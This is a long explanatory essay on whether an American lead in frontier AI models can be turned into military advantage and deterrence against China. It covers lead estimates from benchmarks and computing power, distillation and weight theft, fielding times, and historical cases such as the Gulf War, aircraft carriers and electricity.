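# Using an early lead in AI for defence and deterrence

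## What an AI lead is and what governments want from it

A few American companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the world's strongest artificial intelligence (AI) models, and Chinese companies follow some months behind. Since about 2024, officials, company executives and analysts in the United States have argued that the government should use this lead for military purposes while it lasts. They hope for stronger armed forces, computer systems that are harder to break into, and rivals less inclined to attack. China's government has similar ambitions and its own programmes to pursue them.

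A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. General-purpose means that a single model can write software, summarise intelligence reports and draft a supply plan. A model drops off the frontier when better ones appear, even though it works as well as before. A *capability lead* is the time a rival needs to build or obtain models as good as the leader's present ones. If a Chinese company matches in July what an American company released in January, the lead was six months, whatever the American company has released since. A rival doesn't have to repeat the leader's research. It can steal the model or use *distillation*, which means training a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one to give it some of the same abilities. The defence analyst Paul Scharre (2026) argues that distillation is how Chinese companies make up for their limited access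 to advanced chips.

A lead in AI models is different from a lead in their military use. *Fielding time* is the time between a model's becoming available and its routine use by a military. The *usable window* is the period in which one military has a capability in service and its rival does not. Suppose the capability lead is L months, the leader's military needs F₁ months to field a model, and the rival's military needs F₂. Counting from when the leader's model becomes available, the leader has the capability in service at month F₁ and the rival at month L + F₂, so the usable window is L + F₂ − F₁ months. If, for illustration, the lead is six months and each side needs eighteen months to field a model, the window lasts six months and opens at month eighteen. If the rival needs only ten months, the window is minus two months, meaning that the country with the weaker models has the capability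 in service two months before the leader.

How quickly governments can field new AI capabilities is disputed. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, argued in *2028* (2026) that a government with a new capability in targeting or drone coordination can field it "in weeks, not years". Scharre thinks AI spreads faster than militaries can absorb it, so being first to adopt it matters more than being first to invent it. He cites Britain, which pioneered the aircraft carrier but fell behind Japan and the United States before the Second World War, partly because the government had put the air force in charge of naval aviation. Anthropic partly agrees. It treats model quality and adoption as separate fronts, and allows that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster.

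### Three aims

The first aim, stronger forces, covers anything that helps a military find targets, plan operations, move supplies or control uncrewed vehicles. Scharre reports that the US military used AI in the 2026 war with Iran to rank targets and assemble strike packages while aircraft were in the air. He thinks this was probably the first significant battlefield use of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

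The second aim is to protect computer systems. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help the software's owners fix them, provided they get to use it before an attacker has one as good. When Anthropic gave selected partners early access to its Mythos Preview model in April 2026, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025.

Deterrence, the third aim, means discouraging an attack by changing the result the attacker expects. *Deterrence by denial* does this by making the attack likely to fail, so that the attacker has little to gain from it. In April 2024 Iran launched about 300 drones and missiles at Israel, and Israeli, American and allied defences stopped nearly all of them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, cited the episode in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024) as an example of what superior technology can do.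 But the defences did not deter that attack, and Iran fired on Israel again in October, so the episode illustrates denial but is weak evidence that it deters.

*Deterrence by punishment* works by threatening severe retaliation, whether or not the defender can stop the attack. Early in the Cold War, the Soviet Union had far more troops in Europe than the United States and its allies. American planners made up for this with nuclear weapons. Soviet leaders had to consider that even a successful invasion of Western Europe might bring nuclear strikes on their own country. They never invaded, though nobody can show that the threat was the reason.

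AI could support either kind of deterrence. Repairing a power grid's software supports denial, while being able to break into an opponent's grid supports punishment, and both require much the same skill. Advocates often leave open which they mean. Anthropic's *2028*, for instance, describes a future in which America's "overwhelming AI advantage is a powerful deterrent to aggression" without explaining whether rivals would hold back because their attacks would fail or because they feared retaliation.

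### Earlier American leads

The United States has held large technological leads before. Its monopoly on nuclear weapons ran from the summer of 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. In those four years, the bomb allowed the United States to send most of its wartime army home and still offer Western Europe some protection. But it did not make Soviet leaders compliant: they rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, backed the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948 and blockaded West Berlin that June. The American arsenal was also smaller than it appeared, with only about a dozen bombs in 1947. The United States kept its lead in the number of weapons and bombers for more than a decade after the monopoly ended, and in the 1950s it made nuclear retaliation its declared response to a conventional attack.

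The next lead took longer to build and lasted longer. Scharre recounts how, from the 1970s, advances in semiconductors, computer networks and satellites gave the United States stealth aircraft, precision-guided weapons and GPS. The United States used them in the Gulf War of 1991 against Iraq, which then had the fourth-largest army in the world. The ground war lasted 100 hours. By Aschenbrenner's figures, the American-led coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and over 3,000 tanks. In 2003 American forces took Baghdad in three weeks. So for more than a decade the lead allowed the United States to defeat a regional power quickly and with few losses, although no major power ever tested it. By 2014 Pentagon officials thought the lead was running out.

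A gap as wide as the one in 1991 is rare. Scharre cites the political scientist Stephen Biddle, who found that in land wars between 1956 and 1992, the opponents' military technology was on average less than three years apart.

The Pentagon responded in 2014 with the "third offset", which was meant to use robotics and AI to make up for the larger numbers of Chinese and Russian forces. The first offset was nuclear weapons, and the second was precision weapons and stealth. The third offset pushed the military towards commercial AI companies, which was probably its most useful result. It also persuaded officials that they could secure a lasting advantage, but Scharre, writing twelve years later, judges that they could not. He notes that Ukraine makes four million drones a year, while the US Army is acquiring 50,000. He also expects that within a few months China's military will have AI models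 equal to those the United States used against Iran. Governments had paid for much of the technology behind the earlier leads and could keep a good deal of it secret, whereas companies develop AI for customers all over the world.

### Proposals for using an AI lead

Aschenbrenner makes the boldest case. His essay is a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, a book-length manuscript he released in June 2024. Lawfare reported that he was raising millions of dollars at the time for an investment fund built on the same thesis. He argues that with superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than the smartest people, billions of automated scientists and engineers could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years would then be worth as much as the coalition's technological edge over Iraq, which he puts at 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress. If AI systems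 speed up AI research, a lead of a few months might be enough. He thinks the leader could even destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they were used. That would be a *decisive strategic advantage*, superiority so great and lasting that no rival or group of rivals can resist its holder.

He also wants the lead for safety and diplomacy. With a two-year lead, the United States could pause for six months at a dangerous point to check that its systems were safe, whereas with a two-month lead it would keep racing. Once China's leaders could see that they were going to lose, Washington would offer to leave their internal affairs alone and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if they accepted safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. He thinks a treaty before that point would be hopelessly unstable, because either side could gain so much by breaking it.

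Nearly everything here depends on the first step, that AI can open a military gap of decades in a year or two. The Gulf War figures show what such a gap did to one army, but they are not evidence that AI can create one that quickly, and Aschenbrenner concedes that unknown "frictions" could slow things down. His precedent for the deal also fits poorly. He points to the nuclear nonproliferation regime, in which the United States offered help with civilian nuclear technology in return for restraint. But the treaty at its centre dates from 1968, nineteen years after the American monopoly ended, and the Soviet Union helped to draft it. When the United States alone had the bomb, it proposed a plan for international control, and the Soviets rejected it.

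Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a similar bargain a few months later, with a larger part for allies. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) he called it an "entente strategy", a phrase he took from a forthcoming paper by the research organisation RAND. A coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for AI, scale up quickly, and keep chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. It would use the resulting advantage, "even just a temporary one", to achieve "robust military superiority" (the stick), and would offer a share in the benefits of AI to any country that supported it (the carrot). As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated and be better off accepting the same terms. Amodei called this his "current guess" and hoped it might lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies would permanently keep the upper hand they had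 at the end of the Cold War.

In later statements he still supports the coalition but adds limits on what its members may do. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), as The Decoder summarised it, he argued that democracies should use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. Members of the coalition would defend one another with jointly produced cyberdefences and drones, set aside computing power for classified work and share intelligence. The same essay calls for a ban on fully autonomous weapons inside the United States.

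Anthropic's paper *2028* estimated that American models were "at least several months" ahead of Chinese ones. It argued for tighter chip controls and action against distillation, which it said could extend the lead to between 12 and 24 months. Those measures would also hold back Anthropic's competitors, which is a reason to look for support from people with less at stake, though it does not make the argument wrong.

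Aschenbrenner and Amodei hold what *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the dominance doctrine, the belief that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power over everyone else. The paper points out that this doctrine assumes the builders will be able to control their AI. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark rejects the entente strategy as "fundamentally flawed" and contrary to America's security interests.

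American policy is more practical. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) does say that the country is in a race for "global dominance" in AI and that the winner will reap "broad economic and military benefits". The plan's official summary adds the aim of turning the present advantage into "an enduring global alliance". For the armed forces, however, the plan focuses on adoption. It argues that slow uptake in large organisations, more than any shortage of models, keeps the country from using AI fully, and that the military must adopt it "aggressively" to keep its global preeminence.

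They therefore recommended that the Department of Defense, which has used the name Department of War since September 2025, list the tasks most worth automating and switch permanently to automated versions once they worked. The department was also to set up a virtual proving ground for AI and autonomous systems, and sign agreements with cloud companies for priority access to computing power in a national emergency. Together with the intelligence agencies, it was to keep comparing how far the security services of the United States, its competitors and its adversaries had adopted AI. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 went further in the same direction, with speed as its main theme. The White House had also acknowledged that advanced AI is hard to use where lives are at stake because developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, a problem that faster adoption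 does not remove.

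## How large the lead is and how long it lasts

Estimates of the American lead in 2026 range from almost nothing to about nine months, and estimates of the American advantage in computing power range from 5:1 to 9:1. Most of these figures can be true at once because they measure different things.

### Benchmark scores

Politicians and journalists most often quote the comparison of American and Chinese models in Stanford HAI's yearly survey, the *AI Index Report 2026*. It is based on Arena, a website where people see answers from two models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. In March 2026 the best American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points and the best Chinese one, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464, which gave the American model a lead of 39 points, or 2.7%. In February 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek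 had come within five points. Stanford HAI concluded that the gap had "effectively closed".

The percentage means very little, because the scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would shrink the gap from 2.7% to 1.6% without changing the predicted votes, which depend on the difference in points. Under the chess formula, a player who is d points ahead can expect to win a share of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), so with a 39-point lead, voters would prefer the American model in about 56% of comparisons. That margin is small, but it concerns the questions that Arena's visitors happen to ask, and both models probably answer many of those well. Stanford HAI also reports research suggesting that companies can raise their ratings by adapting models to Arena.

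In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in Arena's test of front-end coding, the building of the visible parts of websites. Axios reported the result under the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published by the British and American governments' AI testing institutes, showed that the model was still behind the best American models at cyberattacks. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached between 28 and 29. In a separate test with 41 flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious result an attacker can achieve. The best American models did so for about 20 of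 the flaws.

The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had found the same pattern in April, when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro against OpenAI's GPT-5.5. These are some of the scores that CAISI (2026) published:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 96% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
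| Fixing real software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 74% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, not public) | 78% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set) | 79% | 46% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% |

Both models are close to full marks on the mathematics test, so it could not show even a large difference in ability. Public tests are also weaker evidence because their questions can end up in a model's training data. The gap is more than 30 points on the two tests with unpublished questions and on the hacking test, which is hard enough to separate strong models. DeepSeek's report relied on tests where its model matched the American ones. CAISI belongs to a government with an interest in the outcome, but it chose its tests before it saw the results.

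### Months of delay

CAISI converts such scores into a delay using item response theory, a method from school examinations. It gives each model i an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)). CAISI then fits these values to all the results and looks up when American models first reached the Chinese model's ability.

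On CAISI's scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. The American model GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, a 460-point gap that multiplies the odds by about 14. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. By DeepSeek's own figures, the lag was only two months.

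Later estimates fall on both sides of eight months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, matched an American model from the previous December overall and one from February in hacking, putting it six and four months behind. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported an estimate by Mozilla, the organisation behind Firefox, for models whose files anyone may download and run. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that in October the research group Epoch AI put the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking and related skills. The writer Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), gave a general figure of six to nine months. These estimates come from different models and tests, so they don't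 show how the lead has changed over time.

A one-month lead matters more when frontier models are improving faster. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the commentator scaling01 estimates that the length of software task that models can handle doubles about every four months. At that pace, a model eight months behind can handle tasks only a quarter as long as those the leading model can.

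### Computing power

The number and quality of a country's chips limit how many models its companies can train and how many copies they can run. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the United States has received 72% of the AI computing power delivered worldwide since 2022 and China about 10%, a ratio of seven to one. Wang gives the same ratio. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at nine to one.

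The gaps between individual sites and companies are even larger. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to estimate that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce chips with roughly 4% of the total computing power of those made by its American competitor Nvidia, largely because export controls keep Huawei from scaling up.

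These figures understate the computing power available to Chinese companies, which also rent chips abroad. The Russian technology site ServerNews (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, put the rented capacity at the equivalent of one million Nvidia H100 chips in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Smuggling adds to the supply. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes trade data suggesting that $3 billion worth of chips reached China through Malaysia.

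A sevenfold advantage in chips is compatible with a lead of only six to nine months. A company needs enough chips to train one good model, and fewer if it can copy what others learned through expensive trial and error. Extra chips let a company run more experiments and more copies of the finished model. The difference in chips would therefore matter more to a military that wanted to run millions of copies at once than to a person comparing two chatbots.

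### Models held back from release

CAISI's eight-month estimate compares models that the public can use. American companies have also built models, such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, that they share with only a few partners. In CAISI's July tests of turning known browser flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, GPT-5.5 41% and Mythos Preview 57%. Counting the restricted model raises the American lead on this test from 20 points to 36. In the hacking challenges, though, GPT-5.5 did slightly better than Mythos Preview. Chinese companies may be holding models back too, and outsiders cannot test those, so all public estimates of the lead leave out an unknown amount of capability on both sides.

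### Distillation

American officials and companies complain about distillation more than about any other way of catching up. A company typically starts by deciding which skills its own model lacks and preparing many prompts that call for them. It sends these to a stronger model, the "teacher", through the paid connection that lets outside software use the model. It saves the answers, along with any reasoning the teacher displays, and discards the bad ones, such as computer code that doesn't run. It then trains its own model, the "student", on the rest, adjusting it to make each successive word of the teacher's answers more likely, which requires no access to the teacher's inner workings.

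In *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, Sebastian Elbaum (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, cites a 2023 Stanford project that produced a capable student model for $600. The teacher was an OpenAI model and the student was Meta's Llama, which Elbaum mistakenly describes as the teacher. The $600 therefore came on top of what Meta had already spent on training Llama. Distillation is cheap for companies that already have a decent model of their own, as Chinese companies do.

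Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and others of sending its models millions of requests from thousands of fraudulent accounts. A report by the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and another committee found that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities taken from American models, but nobody has measured how much. Elbaum admits this and argues by elimination that distillation very likely explains a large part of Chinese companies' progress, because they lack the chips to discover frontier abilities for themselves. The argument is reasonable but loose, because these companies also rent and smuggle chips and do their own research. DeepSeek, for example, developed a cheaper way of training models to reason.

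Distillation may also carry over some abilities better than others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this could explain why Kimi K3 is so much weaker at hacking than at other tasks. This may be because the public versions of American models have safeguards against hacking requests, which leave fewer good answers to copy. If so, the lead may last longest in some of the skills that matter most to a military.

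Companies can slow distillation by checking who their customers are, blocking suspicious patterns of requests and hiding the model's reasoning. These measures all inconvenience honest customers, and hiding the reasoning also makes answers harder to check. The White House plans to share information about foreign distillation campaigns with companies and look for ways to hold the firms behind them accountable, according to a memo described in the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*.

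According to the technology commentator Michael Parekh (2026), in November 2026 Washington and American companies moved simultaneously against distillation, chip smuggling and the renting of chips abroad. Parekh thinks the lead was three to six months and is growing to nine. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) also gives nine months as the upper figure. These estimates cannot be checked yet, because the models that Chinese companies will train under the new restrictions have not appeared.

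### Theft, publication, downloads and staff

A model's *weights* are the numbers set during training, and they are stored in files. A thief who copies the files has the full model and needs only the chips to run it. A theft soon after training could therefore erase the lead in that model, even if its owner has never released it, but would not give the thief the next model.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) draws on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research to rank possible defences. A national policy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems ranked first in importance. The list also includes special hardware that protects a model's weights while the model is running, and tamper-proof modules to store them. Some of these measures cost more than a company can justify commercially, so the paper recommends public money.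 The paper discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells AI security services and might profit from the advice.

Published research used to spread new methods within weeks, and American companies have responded by publishing less. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, according to Fudan University's summary of Stanford's figures. This secrecy does the companies little harm, but it prevents outside researchers from reproducing results or checking claims about safety. American companies also benefit from Chinese research and would lose out if Chinese companies stopped publishing too. China produces more AI publications than any other country, 23.2% of the world's total according to The Next Web (2026).

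Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, and its developer cannot recall it. The leading American companies keep their best models closed, which protects the lead but leaves much of the market for downloadable models to China. The House chairmen found that American businesses widely use Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best models, and because no American alternative competes on both price and performance. They want the United States to build one, but China's military could download that model too.

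People who change jobs take unwritten knowledge with them, such as which experiments failed. So far this has mostly helped the United States. Wang notes that many Chinese researchers move there for higher pay, more computing power and talented colleagues. But The Next Web reports that the flow of AI specialists to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017. Gekker and colleagues call for vetting staff who have access to sensitive systems. Vetting makes theft by insiders harder, but if it led to suspicion of everyone born in China, some of the people who sustain the lead would go home.

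### Whether a small lead could grow

Some people nonetheless expect the lead to widen. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), which opposes an AI race, sets out their reasoning. If AI systems begin to do AI research, they will produce better systems, which will do the research faster, and so on. Whoever is slightly ahead when this starts could soon be far ahead. Aschenbrenner relied on this argument when he wrote that a lead of a few months might be decisive.

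The argument does not distinguish a lead in months from a lead in capability. Suppose that the leader's capability at time t is C(t), and that the rival follows the same path L months later, so that its capability is C(t − L). The lead stays at L months however fast progress becomes, but the difference in capability, C(t) − C(t − L), grows as progress speeds up. If progress speeds up from one unit a month to four and stays there, a six-month lead grows from six units to 24. The lead in months grows only if the leader has some further advantage, such as more chips or discoveries that the rival cannot copy.

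There is some evidence that progress is speeding up. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, scored 174 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, above both the previous record of 169 and the trend. Bogaart and colleagues say that AI's contributions to AI research could accelerate progress, but call the score "just one data point". Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, to see whether they could replace its staff. Mantell and Stewart report that the verdict was "not yet". Those tasks are quite different from training frontier models, so the results are weak evidence about what happens inside Anthropic or OpenAI.

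Parrack argues that the United States has a further advantage in chips. As AI takes over more of the research, a country with nine times the computing power can run more AI researchers and more experiments in parallel. This advantage could shrink if export controls failed, or if China pooled its chips while American companies kept theirs separate. If four American companies split nine times China's computing power equally, each would have little more than twice as much as a single Chinese project. Parrack concludes that the United States has room to slow down for safety, because its main advantage is in chips and a few months of research matter less. This is nearly the opposite of Aschenbrenner's conclusion.

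The leader must also prevent rivals from copying its gains. A company that sells access to its newest model gives rivals a chance to distil it. The company could keep the model for its own research, but it would lose the income that pays for chips, and the weights could still be stolen.

Estimates from 2026 give no sign yet that research done by AI is lengthening the lead, though their methods differ too much for a firm conclusion. If it were, the estimates should have risen through the year. CAISI estimated the lead at eight months in April and about six in the summer, and Epoch AI estimated six to seven months in October for the narrower field of hacking. In November, Wang put the general lead at six to nine months. Parekh thinks it is stretching to nine, but attributes the increase to the new restrictions. If progress has sped up, a lead of the same length may still be worth more than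 it was a year ago.

### Elbaum's plan to buy time

Elbaum thinks the leak is already a military problem. The Pentagon builds its most advanced systems on commercial models, so its advantage over China depends on how far those models are ahead of Chinese ones. Running a model on a classified network stops outsiders from querying that copy, but a rival can still distil the public version. The advantage may then be gone before the military finishes building the model into its systems. Elbaum cites the Arena gap, which fell from 17% in 2023 to 2.7%, as evidence that the advantage is shrinking. The American lead looks smallest on that measure, and CAISI's tests suggest it is larger.

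His first remedy is to place Pentagon liaison officers inside the AI companies, where they would learn of new abilities months before release. When the officers saw a large advance, the National Security Council could issue a "strategic overmatch" designation, and the company would delay the public release while the military had exclusive use of the model. The government would pay the company an "overmatch premium" to make up for lost sales. He points to a recent executive order that set up a voluntary scheme for federal access up to 30 days before release.

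Rivals can start distilling a model within days of its public release. Elbaum argues that a short delay is still worthwhile because American companies bring out new models every four to six months, so with the head start, the next one will be arriving by the time a rival has copied the last. But the release cycle would keep the United States a generation ahead without any delay. The delay extends the military's lead only by its own length. If the military gets a model three months before the public, and a rival needs six months after release to copy it, the military's lead is nine months instead of six. Everyone else, including companies that want to use the model to find flaws in their own software, waits three months longer. The delay also does not protect against theft, and it works only if no competitor releases a similar model in the meantime.

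The second remedy is to use the time well. Elbaum wants the Pentagon to keep training the models on fresh data from the regions where its forces operate, which a rival cannot get by querying the commercial version. He admits that military testing already cannot keep up with the pace of updates, so he proposes automated "safety floors", which check that an update can still do what the previous version could. The training would still be useful if China's models caught up, because it relies on data that only the American military has.

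## Why better models do not by themselves make a stronger military

Elbaum's plan would give the American military a few extra months alone with each new model. Those months are worth something only if the military can put the model to use in time. The case for exploiting an early lead in AI has three premises:

1. The country with the best models will be the first to have them in military service.
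2. Having them in service makes its forces clearly stronger than its rival's.
3. The rival takes long enough to catch up for the advantage to affect a war, or the decision to start one.

Any of these can fail while the other two hold. A military might field a model first but use it mostly for paperwork, or gain a real advantage for three months in which no crisis or conflict occurs.

### Fielding times and the usable window

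The first and third premises depend on the usable window, which is the capability lead plus the rival's fielding time minus the leader's. Suppose, for illustration, that the lead is 6 months, and that the leader's military needs 18 months to field a model while the rival's needs 12. The rival then gets an equally good model at month 6, and both militaries field theirs at month 18. The window is 6 + 12 − 18 = 0, so the leader's military gains nothing from its companies' lead.

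The table changes one number at a time. All figures are in months.

| Case | Lead | Rival's fielding time | Own fielding time | Window | Who has the capability alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 6 | 12 | 18 | 0 | Nobody |
| Longer lead | 9 | 12 | 18 | 3 | Leader, months 18 to 21 |
| Shorter lead | 3 | 12 | 18 | −3 | Rival, months 15 to 18 |
| Slower rival | 6 | 24 | 18 | 12 | Leader, months 18 to 30 |
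| Faster rival | 6 | 6 | 18 | −6 | Rival, months 12 to 18 |
| Faster leader | 6 | 12 | 9 | 9 | Leader, months 9 to 18 |
| Slower leader | 6 | 12 | 30 | −12 | Rival, months 18 to 30 |

Cutting a month from the leader's fielding time lengthens the window as much as adding a month to the lead, and it also opens the window a month earlier. Faster fielding is probably easier to achieve than a longer lead, because a government has more control over its own military than over foreign companies.

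The calculation for a single capability also applies to a steady stream of new models. If the lead and the fielding times stay the same, the models the leader's military uses will always be ahead of the rival's by the length of the window. In the starting case, both militaries would always use equally good models, even though one country's companies stayed six months ahead.

A short lead in AI gives a military advantage only if the rival doesn't field AI fast enough to cancel it. In June 2026 The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, called a lead of three to six months "effectively meaningless" for military purposes, because armed forces need years to absorb AI. That delay alone doesn't quite justify the conclusion, since a six-month lead still produces a six-month window if both militaries need three years. But the longer fielding takes, the more a difference in speed matters. If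 the leader needs 36 months and the rival needs a fifth less time, the rival saves about seven months, which more than cancels a six-month lead.

Fielding time also varies by use. Staff officers could start using a model to summarise reports soon after the security checks, whereas a model that assigns targets has to work with radars, radios and launchers of many different ages. Aaron Estes, a former American defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that most military AI programmes get stuck between the prototype and trusted use. They need clean data, secure computers, clear rules about who may do what, and connections to old systems whose designers never planned for them.

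### Adoption-capacity theory

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who ran the Pentagon's office for emerging capabilities policy from 2022 to 2024, set out a theory of why some militaries get through this faster than others in a 2010 book. According to a review of the book in Strategic Studies Quarterly, *The Diffusion of Military Power*, his *adoption-capacity theory* argues that the spread of a military innovation depends mainly on how much money it takes to adopt and how much an armed force must change to use it. By an innovation he means a new way of fighting, including the training and doctrine that go with it, not just a new device.

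Horowitz expects expensive innovations to favour countries that are already powerful, since few others can afford them, and cheap ones to threaten those countries. Innovations that require major reorganisation should give the first adopter a longer advantage, because rivals cannot simply buy the result. Aircraft carriers require a lot of money and reorganisation, while nuclear weapons are also expensive but require relatively little reorganisation.

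Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, uses the aircraft carrier to show how an inventor can lose its lead. The Royal Navy introduced the carrier in 1918. Because the navy was the best in the world at fighting with battleships, it valued the carrier mainly as a base for aircraft that spotted targets for their guns. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and came to use carriers as mobile airfields that could attack on their own. Even after this was clearly the better use, few navies managed to copy it. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed. By 2018, China had been working on carrier operations for two decades and was only beginning to do them well. Scharre attributes Britain's failure to the air force's control of naval aviation, which is also a matter of organisation rather than the quality of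 British ships.

A new weapon can even hurt the country that introduces it. When Britain launched the *Dreadnought*, a new type of battleship, in 1906, it made its own large fleet of older battleships obsolete. Germany had fewer to replace and, after a period of inferiority, gained ground on Britain.

Horowitz described two possible futures for military AI. If it stays close to commercial AI, companies will spread it around the world and nobody will keep an advantage for long. But if the most valuable uses have no civilian counterpart, as with software that coordinates an entire battle, rivals will find them hard to copy. Very high computing costs would also favour rich countries.

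Horowitz expected armed forces to accept AI most easily where it fits their existing jobs. Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing drone video, threatened no powerful group of officers. The X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on a carrier by itself, might have changed what naval pilots do. The military did not fund its production, which Horowitz blames on bureaucratic resistance. If he is right, militaries will tend to be quickest to adopt the uses of AI that least change how they fight.

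Horowitz was writing about *narrow AI*, systems built for a single task, such as playing Go. Today's frontier models do many tasks, and companies sell them to almost anyone, which looks more like the first future he described. But in an interview for Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026), he said that a chatbot trained on the internet would not help anyone detect a Russian missile launch sooner. That takes specialised data, which a rival cannot get by subscribing to the same model. He also said that a new technology is hardest to use responsibly at the start, when people know least about it. A military that fields AI first will therefore have to learn from its own mistakes, and its rival can learn from them by watching.

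The theory's weak point is measurement. The Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review* objects that Horowitz never properly defines an armed force's capacity to reorganise. This risks circular reasoning, in which a military is judged to have had the capacity because it succeeded. Horowitz proposes three indicators: how broadly a military defines its job, how much it spends on experiments, and how old it is, counting from the last change of regime or lost major war. But the age indicator is ambiguous for the countries at issue here. China's military would date from 1949. The American military would date from the eighteenth century, from 1975 if Vietnam counts as a lost major war, or from 2021 if Afghanistan does.

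The review also notes that the theory leaves out how badly a country wants a weapon. North Korea built nuclear weapons despite having one of the world's poorest economies. A government that feels threatened enough may find the money and force its officers to change.

### What happened with electricity

Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, think electricity is a better comparison for AI than nuclear weapons, which officials often use. Economists call electricity a *general-purpose technology*, meaning that it keeps improving, has uses almost everywhere and needs other inventions and changes before it delivers its full benefits. A factory owner who only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The big gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory to suit. In the United States that took until the 1920s, some four decades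 after the dynamo and the light bulb.

Ding and Dafoe argue that such a technology changes armed forces in the same gradual way. It improves many things, such as communications, lighting, gunnery and propulsion, and the improvements add up. It also helps factories make more weapons. Britain had 154 military aircraft when the First World War began and was making 30,000 a year by the end, and cheap electricity helped make this possible.

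The history of radio shows how long the military changes took. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, and British warships carried wireless telegraphs from 1900. Navies first used radio in war in 1904, but the Royal Navy's worldwide network was still patchy in 1914. Air forces were slower. Aircraft carried radios by the end of the First World War, but the radios worked very badly, and Germany did not equip its whole air force with them until 1938. The US Navy could have begun using radio in 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully. Senior officers disliked it because captains lost their independence once headquarters could reach them at sea.

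Contemporaries were also poor at predicting which military uses of electricity would matter. Magazines predicted electric death rays. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who did as much as anyone to bring electricity into the fleet, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". Radar, one of the most important military uses, did not arrive until around the Second World War.

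Ding and Dafoe expect the advantage to go to militaries that can draw on a strong civilian industry, and they don't conclude that everyone catches up in the end. Their main evidence is Russia. In 1904 the Russians became the first to jam an enemy's radio in war. But Russia had few electrical engineers and no leading electrical companies of its own, and the First World War cut off the foreign parts it depended on. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of Russia's two main armies had 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines. The Germans could follow detailed Russian orders over the radio, and took about 100,000 prisoners.

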